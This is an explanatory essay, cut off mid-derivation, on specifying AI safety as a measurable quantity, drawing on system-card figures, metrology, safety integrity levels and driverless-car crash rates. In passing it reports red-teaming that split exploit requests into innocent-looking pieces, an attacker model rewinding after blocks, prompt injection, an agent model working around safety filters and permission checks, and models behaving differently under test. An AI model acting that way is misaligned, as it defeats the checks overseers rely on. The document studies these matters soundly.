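# How safety can be specified as a measurable quantity for AI systems

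## What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves in situations where its behaviour could do harm. Developers run these tests before they release a system, and the results, usually percentages, help them decide whether to release it and with what protections. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and then answer messages, write code or, with access to other software, carry out whole tasks as "agents".

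Claude Fable 5.1, a language model that the company Anthropic released in September 2026, has several such percentages for a single subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the document in which the company publishes its test results, gives these figures for how often Fable 5.1 responded acceptably on suicide and self-harm:

| Test | Through the API, no system prompt | On claude.ai |
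|---|---|---|
| Single messages that pose a potential risk | 99.30% (± 0.34) | 100% |
| Conversations of several turns | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

Other companies' software sends requests to the model through the API. Claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer site, where a system prompt (standing instructions) comes before every conversation.

None of the four numbers is a better measure of Fable 5.1's safety than the others, even on this one subject. A parent whose adult child talks to the model on claude.ai has most reason to look at the 94%. A start-up that builds a companionship app on the API without writing its own safety instructions should worry about the 60%. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies to real traffic, such as automatic probes that monitor conversations as they happen, so none of the four numbers includes the effect of those safeguards.

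The tests also disagree on which model does best. Through the API, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, had the highest score of five Claude models on single messages (99.67%) and the lowest in longer conversations (54%). The margins of error for longer conversations are wide enough that chance could explain that order, but either way, nobody could pick the safest of the five from these results.

### How an evaluation runs

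An evaluation starts with inputs. Anthropic's main test of single harmful requests uses prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. For longer conversations, the company's policy experts describe an imaginary user's persona, aims and tactics, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes that user's messages. For an agent, the input is a task and a computer environment to do it in.

A configured system then responds. The configuration matters because the same model can run with or without a system prompt, with or without filters around it, and with or without "thinking", the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with thinking on because customers cannot turn it off.

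Next a judge, either a person or a program, decides whether each response was acceptable. A good deal hangs on where the judge draws the line. In one of Anthropic's tests Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injecting a drug, then described in detail how to make an injection safer. The judge counted that as a failure. Anthropic calls its grading deliberately conservative, and many of the responses that failed actively discouraged drug use. A more lenient judge would have produced a higher score from exactly the same text. (Judges also make plain mistakes, a problem that belongs with the definition of behaviour.)

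A system can also fail in the opposite way, by refusing a request that deserved an answer. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for its grant applicants, tells them to count over-refusal as well as harm. Both are needed because a system that refused everything would get a perfect score on harm alone.

The final step is to aggregate the judgements. For single messages, Anthropic reports the share of responses that did not help with the harm. For longer conversations, it reports the share in which the model behaved well throughout, so one bad reply makes the whole conversation count as a failure. That rule and a simulated user who keeps pushing probably account for much of the fall from 99% to 60%. Aggregation also hides where the failures occur. Fable 5.1 scored almost two points below another model, Claude Opus 5, across the 16 policy areas on the API, and most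 of that gap came from illegal substances.

People make choices at every step of a safety evaluation. Anthropic concedes this in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

### Benchmarks, red teaming and monitoring

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of inputs that every system under test receives. Anthropic's election test, for example, has 300 prompts that break its rules and 300 harmless ones. Because the inputs are fixed, a benchmark is easy to repeat and well suited to comparing systems. Its weakness is that the prompts don't adapt to what the system does.

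*Red teaming* is testing by people or programs who try to make the system fail and adjust as they go. It shows what particular attackers managed with a particular amount of effort. Testers at the firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. They never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed these and found that one was permitted defensive work, and that in the other ten the testers had split the job into pieces that looked innocent separately. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working attack, each time with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. It is not obvious how to turn these results into a percentage, or whose failure the four working attacks were.

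Programs can also do this work. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, an attacking model can make 400 calls to the system, is told when a safeguard has blocked it, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach.

*Monitoring* means watching real use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude, after each response, receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which is a good reason not to rely on tests before release. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, and nobody knows what share of all harmful conversations the method catches.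 *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, identifies this as the general limit of monitoring, because there is no ground truth to check against while a system is running.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Metrology (the science of measurement) and statistics have terms for what can go wrong in a safety evaluation, but AI developers have been slow to adopt them. The *Issue Brief* on evaluation practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the metrology of AI safety "still relatively immature".

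The *measurand* is the quantity someone sets out to measure, described fully enough that two people would measure the same thing. For example, "How many minutes does it take to drive from your front door to your desk, leaving at eight on a Tuesday?" comes much closer to specifying a measurand than "How long is your commute?", which is too vague to specify one.

An *estimand* is the true value one wants to know, such as the share of households in a town that own a dog. An *estimate* is the number a test gives for it. If someone knocks on 200 doors and finds a dog at 62 of them, the estimate is 31%.

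*Validity* is the extent to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of the driving exam, which many bad drivers have passed. Similarly, an AI model that can spot errors researchers have planted in a published laboratory protocol may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed. Batalis, a biochemist, warns against treating the first ability as direct evidence of the second.

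*Reliability* is the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A bathroom scale that shows 70, 74 and 67 kilograms within a minute is unreliable. A reliable measurement can still be wrong, as when a scale always shows five kilograms too many.

The 94% for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai comes from conversations about suicide and self-harm with simulated users, outlined by policy experts and played by a language model. The measurand is the share of such conversations in which Fable 5.1 behaves acceptably from start to finish under a near-final version of the site's system prompt. The estimand is the true value of that share over all the conversations the set-up could generate, and 94% is the estimate. Reliability concerns how much the figure would change on a second run. For its automated attack test, Anthropic settled on eight runs per model partly to make the results easier to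 reproduce. Validity depends on whether the simulated users behave like people in distress, which extra runs can't establish.

The quantity being measured can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic notes that its scores for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because it routinely updates its evaluations.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's *propensity* to cause or contribute to harm. Propensity is how readily a model does something, while *capability* is whether it can. A locksmith, for example, is able to break into the neighbours' house but ordinarily doesn't. Common usage of "safety evaluation" is looser, and Anthropic's own system cards also rely on capability tests, for instance to judge whether a model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical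 or biological weapon.

Measuring capability and measuring propensity call for different set-ups. If a model refuses to plan a propaganda campaign, evaluators learn about its propensity but not how good its plan would have been. So to measure capability, Anthropic ran a simulated influence campaign with a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which had no safeguards. The model's performance fell in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and the targets were simulated people. To measure propensity in the same area, it ran the ordinary model through sixteen scenarios in which simulated users gradually revealed their deceptive intent, and counted even partial help as a failure.

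### The model and the system around it

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with identical weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds). Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos to users it has vetted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A statement about "the model's" safety is therefore ambiguous.

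Even a system prompt can reverse a comparison between models. On single harmful requests through the API, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, the lowest rate of five Claude models, compared with 96.34% for Opus 5. On claude.ai, which adds a system prompt, the figures were 99.53% for Fable 5.1 and 98.54% for Opus 5. The margins of error are far too small to explain the reversal. A buyer who chose Opus 5 for its API result and then used it on claude.ai would get about three times as many failures on this test as with Fable 5.1.

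Safeguards can also make capability scores harder to interpret. The earlier Fable 5 passed some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

An AI system may include much more than the developer's software. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement in which people use AI, including other programs, hardware, physical surroundings and staff. Testing a diagnostic model alone does not show whether the doctor reading its output can tell when it is biased, or whether the hospital bought it to cover for a shortage of doctors, though the tool's safety depends partly on both.

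### Accidents and attacks

Safety engineers have long distinguished unintended from intended harm. Habli calls unintended harm an accident or incident, and malicious harm a security event. Harm can be intended without being a security event, as when a surgeon makes an incision.

Safety failures in language models include both accidents and attacks. A wrong answer to a question about the dose of a medicine is an accident. Agents can also cause accidents. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught rare cases, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, of Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, apparently to finish the job a user had given it. In an attack, the user may be the attacker, who asks an agent to do something malicious, or the victim, when an outsider hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads ("prompt injection").

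A system can do well against one kind of threat and badly against another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the document. But it refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models compared.

### What researchers mean by "safety"

Researchers do not share a definition of the harm or failure that a safety evaluation should measure. The participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* came from control theory, robotics, machine learning and language research, and they used the word "safety" in several ways.

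For engineers who build robots and vehicles, safety often means that the system stays within limits on its *state*, such as a car never exceeding the speed limit or a small drone never hitting the ceiling. A great advantage of such rules is that someone can check them exactly. But the rules on the participants' list quickly get vaguer, extending to "bad things do not happen".

Others think of safety as *resistance to adversaries*: a system is safe if it keeps working properly when someone tampers with its inputs. On one version of this view, a claim that a system is safe only makes sense relative to a stated model of the attack.

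The remaining definitions concern people. The workshop report stresses how people understand and perceive a system. According to the report, a system that meets its technical limits may still seem unsafe to those who live with it, and one that gives a right answer for wrong reasons should count as unsafe. Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Whether a risk is unacceptable is a social judgement, and Habli wants the people who bear the risk to help make it.

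The harms that count as safety problems have also changed. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from traditional safety science, which concentrated on damage to human health, property and the environment. They argue that the word "safety" has since expanded to cover different kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harm, such as damage to someone's emotional wellbeing.

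The harmlessness chapter of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 covers biological weapons, political even-handedness and social stereotypes. An engineer in the older tradition might not regard the last two as safety tests. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the concept of safety had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether this widening is progress on the whole. They count disputes between factions of the field among its drawbacks, but they expect it to encourage fuller assessment of risks. They also expect clearer arguments about safety, because the more the word covers, the more pressure there is on anyone who calls a system safe to name the harm they have in mind.

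## Why safety has no fixed unit like the kelvin

A meteorologist in Oslo and a steelworker in Pohang can both give temperatures in kelvins, and anyone can compare their numbers. There is no such unit for the safety of AI systems. Claude Fable 5.1's 99.30% on single messages and its 60% in longer conversations are percentages of different things. Temperature did not get its unit easily, and what physicists needed to define it helps explain what safety lacks.

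### What gives temperature a unit

When a hot brick touches a cold one, heat flows into the cold one until both have the same temperature, a state physicists call thermal equilibrium. If brick A is in equilibrium with brick B, and B with C, then A is also in equilibrium with C. So anyone can order bodies from cold to hot by watching which way heat flows between them, and the order does not depend on any thermometer.

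An order alone doesn't tell anyone how much hotter one body is than another. For that, physicists needed a theory, thermodynamics. A heat engine takes an amount of heat Q₁ from something at temperature T₁, turns part of it into work, and releases the rest, Q₂, to something colder at temperature T₂. For an ideal engine, one that could run equally well in reverse,

Q₂ / Q₁ = T₂ / T₁

If an ideal engine takes in 100 joules of heat from a hot body and releases 50 to a cold one, the cold body has half the temperature of the hot one. The ratio is the same whether the engine runs on steam or air, so the meaning of "half as hot" does not depend on the substance. The theory also defines a zero, the temperature at which an ideal engine would release no heat. Because ratios of temperature have a meaning, equal intervals of temperature do too.

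People still have to choose the size of the unit. From 1954 they based it on the triple point of water, the one temperature at which ice, water and vapour can exist together. According to the French metrology institute LNE, this definition was difficult to put into practice, and impractical below 20 K or above 1,300 K. Since 2019 the kelvin has been defined using a constant of nature, the Boltzmann constant k, which is now exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, according to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in its *SI unit* page on the kelvin. One kelvin is therefore the change in temperature that changes the thermal energy kT by 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules.

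### What arithmetic a scale allows

Whether it makes sense to call one thing "twice" another depends on the kind of scale used to measure them. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes four kinds. It was a reply to a British committee that had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured.

| Scale | What the numbers show | Changes that keep their meaning | Arithmetic allowed | Example |
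|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which class something is in | Any swap of labels | Counting, most common class | Football players' numbers |
| Ordinal | Order | Anything that preserves the order | Median, percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Mean, standard deviation | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Ratios, from a true zero | Multiplying by a positive constant | All of these, and "twice as much" | Length, kelvins |

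The ratio between two temperatures depends on where the scale puts its zero. For water at 60°C and water at 30°C, the ratio is 2 in Celsius, about 1.6 in Fahrenheit (140 and 86) and about 1.1 in kelvins (about 333 and 303). Only the kelvin ratio describes the water itself, because kelvin is the only one of the three scales that starts at absolute zero.

AI safety benchmarks use an ordinal scale when a judge grades answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, as in HEx-PHI. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports a mean HEx-PHI grade of 2.508 for the 13 models it tested. Taking a mean treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. If one model gets two 3s and another gets a 1 and a 5, both average 3. If the top grade were labeled 10 instead of 5, the order of the grades would be the same, but the second model would average 5.5 and look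 much worse. For comparisons between benchmarks, the paper counts every answer graded 4 or above as unsafe, which uses only the order of the grades.

Stevens did not want to outlaw such averages, because they are often useful in practice. Some statisticians object to his whole scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use it to guide data analysis ignore both the classical criticisms and decades of newer methods. But the scheme is adequate for a question as basic as whether "twice as safe" means anything.

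Failure rates, unlike temperatures in degrees Celsius, can be meaningfully compared as ratios, because probabilities have a natural unit and a true zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls scales of this kind "absolute". A failure rate of 2% is twice a failure rate of 1%, but it doesn't follow that the system with the higher rate is half as safe.

### Where safety falls short

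A brick has the same temperature whoever is holding it, but an AI system's safety depends on what people use it for and on who, if anyone, is attacking it. It still makes sense to call some models less safe than others, although some people argue that only applications can be safe or unsafe. Petrol is more dangerous than water almost anywhere, and a model that helped anyone with anything would likewise be risky in most settings.

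One could therefore call a system "at least as safe" as another if it fails no more often in every use and against every attacker. That comparison needs no unit. Unfortunately it leaves many pairs of systems unranked, because each of the two does better somewhere, and then no single number can represent it. In the mathematical theory that Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, wants to apply to AI, a scale is a function φ that gives every system a number, such that

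φ(a) ≥ φ(b) exactly when a is at least as safe as b

Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other. So if neither system a nor system b is at least as safe as the other, no numbers φ(a) and φ(b) can correctly represent how their safety compares.

Taking a majority vote among tests can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Suppose three tests rank three systems, from safest to least safe, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two tests rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A.

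Real tests do disagree about order, sometimes drastically. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent will break rules to hit a performance target. In these scores from five of the models, higher means less safe:

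| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 had the worst score of any model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the best on AgentDojo. Model rankings across the four benchmarks agreed no more than expected by chance (Kendall's W was 0.10, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

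Some of the disagreement between the benchmarks is unsurprising, since they cover different risks. But AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, and the three models against which practically every AgentDojo attack succeeded resisted every attack in InjecAgent. The panel also has only twelve models, and correlations across so few can be unreliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety measures across seven models became +0.02 across eighteen. Even with eighteen models, the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22.

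Safety tests agree much more about the safest and least safe models than about those in between. Khan and Hadfield-Menell combined the prompts and scoring methods of five chatbot benchmarks in different ways. Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest of their 13 models in every ranking, and two models that developers had altered to remove their refusals stayed among the four least safe. A finance model in the middle ranged over nine places. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports a similar pattern when only the wording of the judge's instructions changed. Six models kept largely the same order, and the reversals were concentrated in the middle. This agreement about extremes is of limited help to someone choosing between models, who has usually ruled out the worst ones already.

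There is also no agreed way to weigh different harms against each other. Suppose that in a million conversations, system A gives ten dangerous medical answers, while system B gives none but reveals 100 people's home addresses. Let w be the number of revealed addresses that would be as bad as one dangerous answer. If one revealed address counts as one unit of harm, A does 10w units and B does 100, so A is safer if w is below 10 and B is safer if w is above 10. The size of the kelvin was also a choice, but changing it would not change which of two objects is hotter, whereas changing w can change which system is safer.

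Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, propose combining the severity of a harm with the number of people a system reaches. Body-image problems in one social media user may seem a small harm, for example, but the same problems in millions of users are a large one. The paper leaves the field to agree on how to combine the two measures. Most tests avoid this problem by ignoring severity. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, only two explicitly weight failures by severity. Insurers use money as a common unit, but *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) points out that their methods suit risks with clear monetary damages and can miss those that come from several risks interacting or from effects across society.

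A safety scale doesn't even have an agreed zero point. Einarsson and colleagues list several things that "safe" might mean, including that a system causes no harm, that it does more good than harm, and that it does less harm than whatever it replaces. A self-driving car that kills half as many people as human drivers do is far from zero if zero means no harm, but well past it if zero means as much harm as human drivers cause.

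Halving a failure rate need not halve harm. Suppose a system fails 20 times in 10,000 conversations, and 18 of those failures are insults while two are usable instructions for a weapon. If the developer fixes ten of the insults, the failure rate halves but the danger barely changes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review that draws on measurement theory, sets a basic requirement that a benchmark specify the real-world quantity its scores represent and that differences between scores be interpretable. A percentage of failed prompts meets that requirement only if someone can connect it to consequences.

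Finally, a measurement can change the thing it measures. A thermometer absorbs a little heat from the object it measures, but physicists can calculate the effect and correct for it. An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, and nobody knows how to correct for that. Developers can also spoil a test by accident. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the example of a team that includes a benchmark in the training data for a new version of its system. The team can then no longer use the benchmark to compare the new version with the old one.

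### Thermometers before the theory

Temperature once looked almost as unlikely as safety to get a fixed unit. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, tells the story in *Inventing Temperature*. According to NYU lecture notes on the book, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman marked thermometers by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another".

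Thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water still disagreed in between. Makers could mark those points as 0 and 100 on a mercury, an alcohol and a water thermometer and divide the space between evenly, but when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly, they would have had to compare its volume with the true temperature, which required a thermometer they already knew to be right. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

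In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the most accurate thermometer liquid by mixing hot and cold water. He reasoned that equal amounts at 0° and 100° should give 50°. Of the liquids he tested, mercury came closest to the calculated temperatures. But the calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which John Dalton, for one, did not accept.

In the 1840s, Victor Regnault argued that, whatever the true temperature is, thermometers of one type should at least agree with each other. According to NYU's notes on this part of the book, when an air thermometer read 350°, two mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass read 354° and 360.5°. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within 0.3° of each other, so Regnault chose air. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that theory later supported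 this choice, because the behaviour of an ideal gas has a simple linear relation to absolute temperature.

Safety testers still mostly use their own separate standards, as Halley's workmen did. Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied five scoring methods to the same set of model answers to one benchmark's prompts. The benchmark's own method rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four rated between about 12% and 45% unsafe. Some tests, however, would pass a version of Regnault's check that instruments of the same type agree with each other. Within AgentDojo, Li and colleagues found that models ranked in much the same order across four simulated workplaces, though that order was only weakly related to the order on other benchmarks.

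Early mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different numbers but ranked objects by temperature in the same order. A water thermometer can get the order wrong, because water shrinks as it warms from 0°C to 4°C, but anyone could catch the error by putting two objects in contact and seeing which way heat flowed. Safety testers have no such check on whether a test has ranked two AI systems correctly.

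### Standard conditions

Many physical properties depend on circumstances. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 93°C at an altitude of 2,000 metres, so chemists state the pressure along with the boiling point. A steel bar also has no single strength, so an engineer rates it for a certain load over a certain time and range of temperatures. A bar that is fine for a garden shed may fail in a furnace. The bar's strength doesn't depend on whether anyone has written a standard for it, but without a standard a builder has no good basis for calling it strong enough.

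Evaluators could agree on standard conditions for testing AI systems, as chemists do for boiling points, by fixing a set of tasks, tools and attacks. The results would be comparable, but less useful than boiling points, because chemists can also convert between conditions. They can use the Clausius–Clapeyron equation to get a good estimate of the boiling point at one pressure from the boiling point at another. No one has an equation for estimating Fable 5.1's score in longer conversations from its score on single messages.

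A safety measurement also has to state far more conditions than a physical one. Pressure is one number, and an engineer can describe most of the conditions that affect a steel bar with a handful of numbers. The conditions that affect a language model include anything anyone might type to it and, for an agent, anything it might find on a web page.

### Could a general theory supply a unit?

Perrier regards the lack of common measures as a sign of immaturity. Perrier calls current AI evaluation "a sort of wild-west" and proposes a general theory of measurement for AI as the remedy. One proposed rule would require anyone who reports a measurement to declare which systems it covers, what kind of numbers it uses, how the numbers represent the systems, and which changes to the numbers would preserve their meaning. Engineers would measure hardware directly, in units such as watts. To measure behaviour,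 researchers would borrow from psychometrics, which infers a hidden trait from a pattern of answers.

The history of science offers the best argument for this programme. People long treated hue as a pure quality, and physicists now describe it by wavelength. Temperature measurement had no certain starting point, and on Chang's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, scientists improved the concept and the instruments in alternating rounds. Safety might lack a unit only because it has been through few such rounds.

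In the *Singapore Consensus*, which grew out of a 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, Song and colleagues write that researchers have only recently begun to study metrology for AI risk, and that current methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They expect better metrology to make comparisons more reliable and reduce the need for large safety margins. For AI evaluation more broadly, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes building scales from familiar reference points, as Celsius does with the freezing and boiling points of water, and then ensuring that differences or ratios on those scales are meaningful.

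In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to build scales for two attributes at once without starting from a unit, using only the order of their joint effects. One could try this with the resistance of AI systems and the skill of attackers, which together help determine how often attacks succeed. But the method works only if the systems rank in the same order against every attacker. If Claude Opus 4.6 resists one attacker better than Grok 4.20 does and another attacker worse, adding a resistance score to a skill score cannot reproduce the results. The reversals that Li and colleagues found would break this condition if all four benchmarks measured a single attribute, safety. If they measure several attributes, each might still have its own scale.

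Safety may have no single unit because it covers several different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt use the term "Ballung" for concepts such as poverty and social exclusion, whose scope is fuzzy and shifts with context. Measuring such a concept with one metric loses part of its meaning, so researchers need a table of indices, or different measures for different purposes. Safety looks very much like a Ballung concept. A drone staying below the ceiling, a chatbot resisting an attacker and a hospital deciding which risks its patients should bear have no obvious quantity in common.

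Joel Michell, a critic of psychometrics, argues that its practitioners tend to assume that a trait is a quantity without seriously testing whether it is. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that a statistical model of people's answers can fail to fit, so a good fit is indirect evidence that the trait is a quantity. The limited evidence on AI safety looks mixed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found, in an analysis they call exploratory, that different benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud (an average correlation of 0.84) but not on privacy (0.29). A common scale therefore seems much more likely to work for fraud than for privacy.

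For safety as a whole, the case for several quantities is stronger. Better instruments could measure how often each harm occurs, but not how many revealed addresses are as bad as one dangerous medical answer. Perrier may still be right about narrower quantities, and concedes that a single linear scale might not exist even for capability. Scientists in the eighteenth century faced a similar problem with temperature and had to separate how hot a body is from how much heat it takes to warm it. The two quantities now have different units, the kelvin and the joule.

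## Safety as a failure probability under stated conditions

Engineers who build brakes, chemical plants and aircraft have no unit of safety either, so they measure how often a specific failure occurs. They define the failure, choose a measure of exposure such as hours or miles, and state the conditions under which they count failures. The resulting rates are comparable when they describe the same failure under the same conditions.

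### Dangerous failures per hour

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic equipment that prevents accidents, such as a sensor that stops a factory press when someone reaches into it. Engineers first write down what the equipment must do, which is its safety function, and then decide how likely it must be to perform that function. The IEC, which publishes the standard, calls this likelihood safety integrity (IEC, 2022).

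Safety integrity comes in four levels, known as SILs. Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, lists two sets of limits, one for functions that come into use more than once a year and one for functions that come into use less often:

| Level | Frequent use: dangerous failures per hour | Rare use: chance of failure each time |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
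| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 at most one per 100 million. These hourly limits roughly agree with the limits on failures per use when a system is used once a year. For SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ failures per hour over the 8,760 hours in a year comes to about 0.09 failures, and a valve that is used once a year and fails one time in ten averages 0.1.

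Omron's *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change* explains that a level always belongs to a particular safety function, and that the standard does not fix which level a given application needs. Engineers determine the level from a risk assessment. The risk they may leave in place depends on what people will accept, which IEC describes as "based on the current values of society".

Hourly failure rates suit parts that wear out. IEC puts systematic failures, such as those caused by design mistakes, in a separate category, and most of a language model's failures are of that kind. The model fails when it gets an input it handles badly, so its failure rate depends on how often such inputs arrive.

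Other industries measure exposure in different units. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites limits of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. Because the units differ, these limits don't show whether an aircraft is safer than a warehouse robot, but neither industry needs that comparison.

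### Crashes per mile

Driverless cars are the AI systems with the best record of this kind. The latest figures, which Waymo (2026) released in September, cover 271.3 million miles that its taxis drove in five US areas without a human driver, up to the end of June:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
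| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Measuring crash risk requires both the number of crashes and the number of miles driven. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crash count in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell.

The choice of which crashes to count matters too. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Until 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, whereas people rarely report such things to the police. The researchers reviewed 736 crashes of automated cars on public roads and judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them. Counting only crashes that a person would probably report, Waymo's driverless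 cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction. Waymo's own figure is 82%, from a later and much longer stretch of driving.

Waymo's cars are "Level 4", which means they drive without supervision only under certain conditions, called the *operational design domain*. The domain may specify the roads, weather and speeds, and a crash rate applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, compared with 0.67 and 0.56 for Waymo's cars. The cars' highest rate is 0.86, in Los Angeles, although human drivers have a much lower rate there than in San Francisco. The cars' injury crash rate therefore ranges from 65% below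 the human rate in Los Angeles to 90% below it in San Francisco.

Waymo's benchmark of human driving covers city streets but not freeways. In November 2026 California barred the company's cars from freeways, and days later Waymo issued a recall over closed freeway lanes (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). California's regulators could not have used the benchmark to judge whether the ban was justified.

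### The conditional failure probability

The same method works for a language model, with one addition. Rain does not try to make a car crash, but some users do try to make a chatbot misbehave, so the conditions have to include the attacker. For a fixed system configuration, the *conditional failure probability* is

F(n | B, E, A) = the probability that behaviour B occurs at least once in n interactions, in environment E, facing adversary A

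The parts of the formula are as follows:

- B is the behaviour that counts as a failure, such as revealing a customer's address to someone else.
- E is the environment: who uses the system, for what, in which languages, and with what data and web pages within its reach.
- A is the adversary, including what the attacker wants, knows and can spend. It can be "none", but the evaluator has to say so.
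- n is the number of interactions. An interaction may be a message, a conversation, an agent's task or an attempted attack, and 1,000 messages are a very different amount of exposure from 1,000 tasks.

The system configuration has no letter because it is fixed. If a developer changes the system prompt or removes a filter, that creates a different system with its own F. Strictly, B is part of the event and only E and A are conditions, but writing all three after the bar makes it harder to quote the number without them.

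The *per-interaction rate* is F for a single interaction:

p = F(1 | B, E, A)

If every interaction has the same probability p of showing B, and none affects any other, the chance that none of them shows B is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Therefore

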